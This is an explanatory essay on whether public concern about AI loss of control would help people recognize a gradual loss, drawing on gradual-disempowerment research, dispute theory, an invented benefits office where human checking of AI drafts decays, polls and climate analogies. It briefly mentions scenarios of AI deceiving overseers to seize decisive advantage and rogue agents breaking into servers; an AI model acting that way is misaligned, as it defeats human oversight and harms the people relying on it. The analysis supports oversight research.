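# Public worry about losing control of AI, and whether people would recognize the loss

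## What is the difference between worrying about AI control and recognizing its loss?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Some researchers use the phrase more broadly, for a situation in which people can no longer steer their economy or government because AI does most of the work in them. In polls, large majorities say that they fear something of this kind, or that they want humans to keep AI under control. But people can fear an outcome for years and still fail to recognize it while it happens, so widespread worry doesn't guarantee that the public would notice a loss of control.

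*Stated worry* is the concern about losing control of AI that a person reports in a survey. *Recognition* is seeing that a particular change now under way is a loss of human control, and identifying its cause. A person can worry about a loss and still not recognize it. For example, a man may tell people he dreads going deaf, and then, when his hearing begins to fail, conclude that his family has started mumbling. He has noticed that conversation got harder, but he is wrong about what changed and why.

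It is hard to test whether worrying about losing control of AI leads people to recognize the loss. No study has observed a society losing control to AI, so most of the evidence comes from analogies of varying relevance, such as how people have responded to climate change or the erosion of a democracy.

### Sudden and gradual loss

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on the subject seldom define control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Applying this definition requires specifying who is in control and at what level. A delivery company's drivers steer its trucks, but the company controls its deliveries as long as the parcels arrive. Handing a task to a machine is therefore not in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary delegation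 from permanent disempowerment, and argues that people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action. This distinction matters for recognizing a loss of control, because anyone who treats every use of AI as one will raise many false alarms.

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden loss of control, in which a capable system with its own goals acts to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving the people in charge of it. People might understand this too late, but they could point to a specific event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state declines as AI replaces human participation in them. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its operators ask.

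They start by observing that these large systems serve people tolerably well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. The systems do so partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their work, and make what people want because people have the money to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security service. Culture had a similar rough safeguard, since beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

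If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way households get money, so households have less to spend and firms have less reason to cater to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses little when its citizens are badly educated or angry. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", political scientists' term for a state that relies on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people, which tends to leave it freer to ignore them. They use the comparison as an illustration and do not estimate how large the effect would be. The comparison also understates their worry, since an AI-run state might not need the human police and officials that an oil state still needs.

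Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can't be relied on to check one another, because influence between them can run in either direction. Voters can have the state step in if the economy stops serving people, but an industry can also use its money to shape public policy and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state instead polices what AI does to culture, it gains a say over what citizens read and hear about the state. Competition also discourages restraint, because a firm that insists on close human oversight is likely to lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face much the same pressure from their rivals.

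The paper then raises the question "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and gives the answer "Not necessarily." Its reason is that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and opinion in favor of replacing more of them. This explains why people who fully understood what was happening could still fail to stop it, but it doesn't address whether they would notice.

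The rest of the paper gives several reasons to doubt that people would notice. People have never lived without institutions that needed them, so they may not realize how much they benefit from being needed. Living standards might also rise during the decline. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the growth hides the shift. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Researchers would have trouble measuring any of this because they have no outside reference point for many of these systems. These are arguments from how institutions work, not findings about what people notice. Critics also dispute the larger scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, singles out its assumption that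 AI progress continues without interruption.

Sahoo (2026), who accepts the scenario, argues in *Memetic Capture* that people would fail to notice only cultural disempowerment. On this view, they recognize economic disempowerment because they notice when they cannot find work, and they likewise recognize when their votes stop counting. Culture, however, forms the preferences by which people would judge that they had lost something, so a change in those preferences does not feel like a loss. That mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo also includes the failure of recognition in the definition of "memetic capture", so the definition is not evidence that such failure occurs. The claim about the economy also seems hasty. Someone out of work knows it, but she may not know whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a bad manager, and still less whether her unemployment is part of a general decline in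 human influence.

### From an experience to a grievance

Legal scholars faced a version of this problem when they asked why so few of the injuries people suffer become disputes. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from injury to dispute into three steps, and their main example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. These workers had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. *Naming* happened when they came to see the condition as an injury. *Blaming* happens when a worker holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer at fault, which turns the injury into a grievance. *Claiming* happens when he takes the grievance to whoever is responsible and asks for a remedy.

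A person has a grievance only if they feel wronged and believe something could be done about it, even if that is unlikely. Grumbling about the weather doesn't count, and grumbling about inflation may not either, because the complaint is against nobody in particular. Most injuries never lead to a complaint to the party at fault, because people don't see them as injuries, blame themselves, or complain only to a friend.

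To cover a loss of control over AI, the sequence from naming to claiming needs a step added at each end. Before people can name a problem, they have to notice that something has changed. The shipyard workers could, in a sense, skip this step because a man knows when he is short of breath, but a change in how an office reaches its decisions causes no physical symptoms. After claiming, people have to act together. A successful claim usually gets one person one remedy, and Felstiner and colleagues point out that courts encourage this. People hurt by a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but the court awards them money. The same paper also describes a claim that brought people together. After a Chicago woman whom police had strip-searched over a traffic citation talked on television about winning damages, hundreds of women telephoned the station with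 similar stories. Experiences that each had treated as a private shame became a complaint about police practice.

People can worry about AI and still fail at any step from noticing a loss of control to correcting it. A woman who expects loss of control to look like a machine revolt may sincerely watch for one and notice nothing, because no revolt is happening. Or she may notice that her bank, her doctor's office and her city now all reply to her through AI, but see this only as a convenience. She may come to resent it, yet see it as a part of progress that nobody in particular chose. If she does find someone to blame, she may not know how to complain. If she complains and wins, the bank fixes her account but the arrangement stays the same. At any of these points, she could truthfully tell a pollster that she is very worried about humans losing control of AI.

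The framework fits the AI case imperfectly, in ways that make recognition look harder. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person undergoing it disvalues. Someone whom an AI-run service treats quickly and fairly has had no such experience, even if nobody could any longer correct the service when it went wrong. Researchers would also find the failure to recognize a loss of control hard to measure. In the article's hypothetical example, 30 percent of a group exposed to radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 percent know that they are sick. The gap between the figures measures the failure of naming, and a researcher can then ask which people are sick without knowing it. This works because doctors can establish how many people are ill, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for the loss of human control over a society.

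### An invented example: the benefits office

In a made-up example, a city office uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing support. The system reads each application and drafts a decision, which an official approves or overrules. Officials overrule 20 percent of drafts in the system's first year, then 12, 6, 3 and 1 percent in the following years.

In the fifth year, a claimant gets a letter, signed in an official's name, refusing her application because her income is too high, but the income figure is wrong. She sees only her own letter and no percentages, and she wonders whether she filled in the form badly. If she decides that she did, Felstiner and colleagues would expect her not to complain, since people who blame themselves seldom do. Her case then appears in the statistics as one without an appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns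 against judging an objection procedure by the number of objections, because people may not know that the procedure exists or may fear that using it will count against them.

The official who signed the letter has a better view, but a limited one. In the first year he corrected one file in five. Now he changes one in a hundred, and because the drafts are so good, the office has given him more files to review. He would sincerely say that he checks them all, but he sees only the errors he catches, because one he misses looks exactly like a correct draft he agreed with.

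A city council member reads in the annual report that overruled drafts are down from 20 percent to 1 percent, decisions go out faster, and appeals are flat. The vendor promised these results when the council bought the system, so she has no particular reason to ask about them.

She may well be right. The share of drafts that officials overrule is roughly the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong drafts that officials catch (ignoring correct drafts overruled by mistake), so it can fall if either factor falls. Suppose that in the first year 25 percent of drafts were wrong and officials caught 80 percent of those, which gives the 20 percent. The table follows two histories from there, one in which the drafts improve and officials check them as well as before, and one in which the drafts never improve and officials catch fewer of the errors.

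| Year | Drafts overruled | Drafts improve: share wrong | Drafts improve: wrong decisions sent out | Checking decays: errors caught | Checking decays: wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 3% | 48% | 13% |
| 3 | 6% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | 3% | 3.75% | 0.75% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.25% | 0.25% | 4% | 24% |

The council member's page is the same in both histories, at least as long as wrongly refused claimants stay quiet. If the office decides 10,000 cases a year, then in the fifth year it sends out 25 wrong decisions in one history and 2,400 in the other.

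Mixtures are also possible. Suppose that by the fifth year 5 percent of drafts are wrong and officials catch a fifth of those, so they again overrule 1 percent. The office now sends out 4 percent wrong decisions, down from 5 percent in the first year, so claimants as a group are better off than when the system arrived. But the human check has mostly gone, and the city would find this out only if the drafts got worse. This is relative disempowerment at the scale of one office, and hardly anyone involved could point to a harm they have suffered.

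Research on automation gives some reason to suspect that human oversight decays. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves people with the monitoring they are worst at, and Green's 2022 argument that human oversight of government algorithms is in practice a rubber stamp. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI itself erodes the abilities that oversight requires. But deference does not always grow over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. This general research can make one of the two histories of the invented office more likely than the other, but it cannot establish which one took place.

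Formal safeguards would not settle whether people had lost control of AI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes passages from the European Union's AI Act that call for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, and to be able to disregard or reverse it. A trained official with a working override button could meet both requirements whether or not control had been lost.

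Fairly cheap tests could tell the two apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several, including having officials record their own judgment before they see the draft and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed with it. If checking had decayed, new reviewers who re-decided 200 of the drafts that officials approved in the fifth year should find about 48 errors. If the drafts had improved, they should find no more than one or two. But someone has to order the audit, and the claimant doesn't know there is anything to audit, while the council member sees a success. The official might not welcome the stricter procedure either. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* also reports, found that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't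 require this. All three could be among the people who tell pollsters they fear losing control of AI.

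## What do people say when they are asked?

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About a week later, the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults in that survey said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

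Quinnipiac's question measured a fear, though, and AP-NORC's measured a wish, and people can have the wish without the fear. Most airline passengers would call it extremely important that mechanics inspect the plane, including passengers who aren't afraid of flying. What the public worry is about depends a good deal on the question, so it helps to know that before asking whether the worry could help anyone recognize a loss of control.

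### Fears, wishes and general unease

Quinnipiac's 73 percent consists of 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. The concern was about what future systems "could potentially" do, so the figure doesn't measure how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in a hundred still has good reason to be very concerned.

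Fear was already at roughly this level three years ago. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's short summary of a YouGov survey, reports that in August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Believing a threat is possible differs from being concerned about it, so comparing the two surveys can't show a trend, but they do suggest that the fear of extinction didn't begin with the news of 2026.

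Fear of AI acting on its own is also common, but in each comparison people ranked something else above it. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people will use the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes polling in which voters leaned toward fearing economic disruption more than AI falling out of human control.

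The largest majorities want AI to be controlled. Besides AP-NORC's 8 in 10, Quinnipiac found that 91 percent think it is very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Nearly everyone can support these measures, whether they fear extinction, fraud or a faulty pharmacy chatbot.

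Pew Research Center regularly asks about something even vaguer. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28. Asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, 52 percent said more concerned than excited, 37 percent said equally both, and 9 percent said more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 in 2022, jumped to 52 in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. Among adults under 30, it kept climbing, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay reports that the share of people worried about AI has fallen over the past three years, to around four in ten. This contradicts Pew's results less than it might seem to, because almost all of the rise Pew found came before those three years.

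A person can be more concerned than excited about AI without thinking about control. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, sounds uneasy about AI, but not about losing control of it. She told the Associated Press that she expects AI to make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, and that the speed of its development doesn't really bother her.

### Questions about a gradual loss

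None of these questions is about a gradual loss of human influence. The table sorts them by what they measure and the period they cover.

| Poll | What the question measures | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, human survival | Fear of extinction | The future |
| CBS News, AI models harming people on their own | Fear of AI acting alone | The future |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, humans or AI agents | Which of two fears is greater | No stated period |
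| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Wish for human control | What the government should do |
| Pew Research Center, concerned or excited | General unease | The present |
| Pew Research Center, number of jobs | Expected economic effect | The next 20 years |

Recognizing a loss of control means noticing a change already under way. Only Pew's question about feelings is clearly about the present, and even then people report a mood rather than something they have seen happen.

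AP-NORC's phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans. In the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system may do exactly what its operators ask while nearly everyone else loses influence. AI would then be under human control in the sense most people probably have in mind, so a respondent who cares a great deal about human control could be satisfied with that situation.

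A few findings come closer to a worry about gradual disempowerment. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and that far more expect AI to erode than to improve people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. The people who expect this erosion foresee a slow decline, but in abilities and relationships rather than in influence over the economy or the state. The 71 percent who told Pew in June that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years are describing the first step of the economic version of gradual disempowerment, but they may be thinking only of unemployment. The question does not cover the further step, in which firms and governments stop needing people and so stop catering to them.

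The closest match comes from focus groups rather than a poll. The Foundation for American Innovation essay describes groups of young Americans, convened for *The New York Times*, who worried that AI is already shifting power and control from workers to employers. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, but they show that ordinary people can form it without a researcher suggesting it.

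Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the AP-NORC story, had both versions in mind. He talked about the robots in *Terminator* and pictured self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. The trucks are much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he called them a worry about jobs.

A pollster who wanted to measure recognition could ask something like "Compared with five years ago, do people like you have more say, less say or about the same say in decisions that affect you?" and then ask those who answered "less" what had changed. The second question should not mention AI, because recognizing the loss includes identifying its cause. The claimant in the invented benefits office would probably answer "about the same". The answers would show only what people believe, so a researcher would still need separate evidence of whether they had lost any say.

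### How the question shapes the answer

A pollster who asks people about human extinction also brings it to their attention. This is the simplest effect of prompting, and no pollster can avoid it when asking about a named issue. The answer choices also affect the results, and polls on slowing AI down show by how much.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favored an immediate pause on its development until someone proves it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent chose slowing down. In the CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The different answer options probably explain most of the gap between the institute's result and Quinnipiac's,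 rather than a softening of opinion, because Pew's measure of concern barely moved during that year. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least about a third of all adults must have backed both that and an immediate pause. They could do so because the institute let them support each policy separately, without asking them to choose between the two.

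Offering a "not sure" option also changes answers, though not always the main result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February in which 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about the right pace, 2 percent too slowly and 16 percent not sure. AP-NORC's figures in October were 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, which leaves almost no one unsure. If opinion was otherwise the same in both surveys, nearly all the people who would have said "not sure" chose "about right" or "too slow" in AP-NORC's. The share who said AI was moving too fast was about the same in both, which is some evidence that the worried majority is real.

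Small differences between polls mean little. In a poll of May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, a similar question got that answer from 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents, which puts the whole country somewhere in the sixties. It seems unlikely that public concern about AI fell that much in three weeks.

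A known weakness of agree/disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, because it is polite or quick, or because they have no opinion and the statement sounds reasonable. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." Some of those people might also have agreed that such products make them feel at ease. Pollsters can test for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

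Quinnipiac and AP-NORC mostly avoided the problem by asking how concerned people are or how important something is. That format has a milder version of the same fault, since respondents can call everything important. But politeness can't explain the whole result, because AP-NORC's respondents rated some goals higher than others. About 8 in 10 gave high importance to human control and a similar share to protecting workers, while only about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

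Experiments could separate these effects properly, but few researchers have run them on AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were a person affects how people see it. The 815 participants, all living in the United States, answered similar questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four of the packets were neutral explainers, two about language models and two about recommendation systems. For each subject, one version used humanlike descriptions and the other avoided them. For example, the first version described how language models "behave in ways" that contradict theory, and the second used "exhibit patterns" instead. A fifth packet contained articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI to nuclear weapons.

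The humanlike language made little or no difference to people's views. The catastrophe packet, which 97 participants read, shifted their views substantially. The survey covered five subjects, including loss of control, job replacement and responsibility for harm. On loss of control, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, but this matters less here because the researchers measured the change in answers, and those people will tend to agree both before and after reading.

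This is some evidence that pollsters needn't worry much about whether to say AI "acts" or "operates", though it is indirect, since Hou and colleagues varied the articles and not the wording of the questions. The effect of the warnings is harder to interpret. Participants may have learned about dangers they hadn't considered, or they may have guessed what the researchers expected of people who had just read three alarming articles. They answered right after reading, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the change would have lasted a week. Still, if less than an hour of reading can change people's answers, a month of alarming headlines plausibly can too.

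It is less clear whether the news raised worry in 2026. Quinnipiac's September release opens with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have inflated the 73 percent. But the share of people who said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55 percent in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53 percent in the September poll. This is only weak evidence that the news had no effect, because a rogue agent that breaks into a distant company's servers might not change what people expect for their own daily lives. If the news did have no effect, that is not altogether reassuring, because worry that stays the same in quiet and eventful months doesn't help people tell them apart.

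### What people name without a prompt

Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. For the July round, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points (Gallup, 2026).

In that round, about three of the 1,200 people gave an answer that fell under "Advancement of computers/technology", the category where "AI" most naturally belongs. That share rose to 1 percent in August and stayed there in September, according to Gallup's running table of results, *Most Important Problem*. The environment, including climate change, also drew 1 percent in both months. In September, 31 percent named an economic problem, 30 percent the government or poor leadership, and 10 percent immigration.

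Almost every issue shows a similar drop when the question doesn't name it, so the drop doesn't mean that the 73 percent were insincere. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important 16 issues were to their vote in the congressional elections. The table compares some of those ratings with Gallup's answers from September.

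| Issue | Pew Research Center: very important to their vote | Gallup: most important problem, unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 31% |
| Democracy | 73% | 3% |
| Healthcare | 68% | 3% |
| Education | 62% | 1% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 1% |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Guns | 45% | under 0.5% |
| AI (Gallup: computers and technology) | 44% | 1% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

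Gallup interviews all adults while Pew's figures are for voters, and their categories don't match exactly, but the gaps are far too large for these differences to matter. Guns and education drop at least as steeply as AI does, and few people would say that Americans are only pretending to care about guns or their children's schools. Gallup's own surveys show the same gap. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters by telephone in October about 11 named issues. Climate change scored lowest, with 29 percent calling it extremely important to their vote.

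The open question measures *salience*, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how important it seems compared with other issues. Gallup's percentages for September add up to 133, so the average person named about 1.3 problems. If every adult considered AI the third most serious problem, Gallup's figure for it could be close to zero.

The word "today" also matters. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems, and someone can be very concerned about those while thinking that the country's most important problem today is the price of groceries. The category is also imprecise. It could include people who are upset about smartphones, and it could miss people whose concern is AI, since someone afraid of losing her job to AI might say "jobs" and someone angry that Congress won't regulate AI might say "the government". One percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have AI on their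 minds, though better sorting probably wouldn't turn it into a large number.

AI doesn't rank high among the issues voters consider important, whether or not a survey mentions it. It ranks eleventh of the 16 issues Pew asked about. Among voters backing Democratic candidates, 54 percent call it very important, compared with 34 percent of those backing Republicans. In both groups, more voters dislike than like politicians who support building data centers near them, by a much wider margin among those backing Democrats.

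All the polls cited so far are American. The widest comparison that includes other countries is a Gallup survey about the biggest problem in each country. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. The economy came first worldwide, but Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries. According to Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), the other main concerns were work, governance and safety, and daily experiences and perceptions shape people's answers more than outside indicators alone do. Americans are therefore not alone in naming problems close to their daily lives, but the survey doesn't measure how much people elsewhere fear losing control of AI.

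An issue that few people name as the top problem can move up the list quickly when something happens. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and fewer than 1 percent did by August 2026. In Gallup's table for 2026, the share naming war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. A sudden loss of control over AI, with a visible disaster, would presumably push AI up the list in the same way, and the worry people already report might help them quickly understand what they were seeing. A gradual loss would have no single event to draw their attention.

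The federal debt may be a better guide to how people treat a large problem that builds up slowly. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports an October survey in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation was picked by 46 percent, and the debt and government spending by 13 percent, although the government had just spent more on interest in a year than on national defense. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels rising prices, whereas the debt is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives. Some voters may have thought about it and decided that it can wait. They can at least look up the size of the debt, because the Treasury publishes it, but nobody publishes a figure for how much influence people have lost to AI.

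## What does climate change show about concern, recognition and action?

Climate change also builds up slowly, but scientists can measure it, and researchers have studied how the public responds to it in far more detail than they have for AI. Failing to recognize climate change is a different problem from failing to act on it. The summary "people worried and emissions kept rising" combines the two, so it is a weak basis for predicting how people would respond to AI.

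A man who knows that his car's exhaust warms the planet, worries about it, and drives to work anyway shows a *value-action gap*, the difference between the concern people express and what they do about it. Another man's cellar floods after a record downpour, and he blames the drains. He may work hard to get the drains fixed, but he hasn't connected the flood with climate change. Making that connection is *attribution*, which here means linking an experienced change to a cause or to someone responsible. A public with a value-action gap would see that it was losing control of AI and still not stop it, while a public that failed at attribution wouldn't know it was losing control.

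### Worrying and not acting

Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* discusses a survey by Andre and colleagues (2024), for which Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine percent wanted their national government to do more, close to the 91 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI guardrails are important.

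The respondents did not have to give any money when they said yes, so 69 percent is probably not the share who would really pay. But in a separate American sample of about 2,000, people who said they would give the 1 percent donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than the others did, so the answers carry some information.

Andre and colleagues also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43, which was 26 points too low, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. Each extra point in a person's guess went with an extra 0.46 points in their own chance of saying yes. If the guesses drive the willingness, correcting a 26-point error would raise the willing share by about 12 points. But willingness could also drive the guesses, because people who would give the money may assume that others are like them.

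Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Report 2026* (2026) has since added a question about how people think others in their country see the threat of climate change. A similar question about AI would show whether people who are worried about it know how many others are worried too.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured both real effort and stated belief. They recruited 59,440 participants from 63 countries, mostly through online platforms. Each participant received one of 11 short interventions meant to encourage climate action or, in the control group, read a literary passage. Participants then rated four statements about climate change (for example, that it poses a serious threat to humanity) and nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media.

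Last, participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they finished, the researchers paid for a real tree. The task is a useful test because it is tedious, so each tree takes some effort from the participant.

| What the researchers measured | Average | Largest gain from any intervention |
|---|---|---|
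| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | 85.7 | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | 72.2 | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact online | 56.9% | 12.1% |
| Pages finished to plant trees (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None |

The table puts belief at 86 percent of its maximum and effort at 65 percent, but this difference doesn't establish a value-action gap because the two scales aren't comparable. An average belief score of 86 doesn't mean that 86 percent of people believe in climate change, and it doesn't imply how many pages a person with that score should finish. Half the participants finished all eight pages, although none were required. Those who believed more strongly or supported more of the policies also tended to plant more trees, so their stated views were related to what they did.

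The experiment shows that an intervention can raise concern without raising effort. Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change increased sharing more than any other intervention, yet they reduced tree planting. Part of the reason may be that the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people have limited time for a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five interventions increased planting.

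One of those five interventions corrected people's impressions of what others think, roughly the remedy Andre and colleagues propose. Without the adjustment, it did not increase belief, policy support or sharing, and it reduced planting. This counts only somewhat against the 12-point estimate, because the intervention told participants how many of their compatriots call climate change an emergency, not how many would pay to fight it.

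People can also act without worrying much. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same experiment to compare the more liberal and more conservative halves of the control group. The liberal half averaged 80.7 on belief and the conservative half 74.2, but they completed 5.02 and 5.09 pages of the tree-planting task, a negligible difference. Belief also predicted tree planting less well among conservatives. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that some conservatives may have planted trees to preserve nature rather than out of concern for the climate. Judging who was worried by who planted trees would therefore often give the wrong answer.

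A worried person may do nothing for ordinary reasons. The driver may live where no bus runs and be unable to afford an electric car. He may have driven the same road for twenty years and no longer think of it as a choice. His own exhaust makes no measurable difference to the climate, so he may see no point in giving up the car if he expects everyone else to keep driving. *More talk, no action?* (Rüttenauer, 2023) points out that even a person who sees a high risk has an incentive to leave the effort to others, because if they succeed, he will benefit whether or not he helped.

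*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared many strategies and found that telling people about their carbon footprints did not change their behavior. Some other strategies worked better.

The driver's worry can still have effects through governments that it doesn't have through his private habits. He might vote for a new bus line if offered one, for example. Andre and colleagues found that countries where more people say their compatriots should fight global warming had also passed more climate laws and policies, though the correlation was weak (0.20). Similarly, an office clerk may fear what AI is doing to her workplace and still use it all day, because her colleagues do and her manager now sets the workload on the assumption that everyone uses it. We can infer little from her use of AI about what she fears or has noticed.

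### Living through an effect and missing the cause

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Respondents rated how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves, heavy storms, wildfires, heavy rain and droughts in their country over the last decades. The average rating was 3.80 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

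The survey also asked about five climate policies. Support depended heavily on who would visibly pay. While 82 percent of respondents very much supported protecting forests and land, 29 percent very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22 percent higher taxes on foods such as beef and dairy. Cologna and colleagues averaged the answers into one measure of support. Separately, they modeled the average share of each country's population exposed to extreme weather each year over the past few decades.

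People who attributed extreme weather to climate change supported climate policies more. For five of the seven kinds of weather in the model, support was unrelated to a country's exposure. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy precipitation, but neither result held up once land area and how many people in a country already believed in climate change were taken into account.

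This correlation can't show that blaming climate change for disasters increased people's support for climate policies, though it may be evidence that disasters change minds only when people see the cause. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that people who already favor climate policies may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm. Trust in scientists could also increase both attribution and support.

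The measures also have limits. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whose homes had flooded, and a wildfire in California counts toward the exposure of someone in Boston. Someone who has never experienced bad weather can also answer "very much" to the attribution question because of what they read in the newspaper. The answers therefore measure a general belief about a country's weather, rather than whether people recognize the cause of damage they have experienced themselves.

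Some of the results also suggest that people can support climate policies without first attributing extreme weather to climate change. Support rose with exposure to droughts, floods and wildfires even among people who attributed little to climate change. African countries had some of the lowest attribution in the survey but particularly high support for climate policies.

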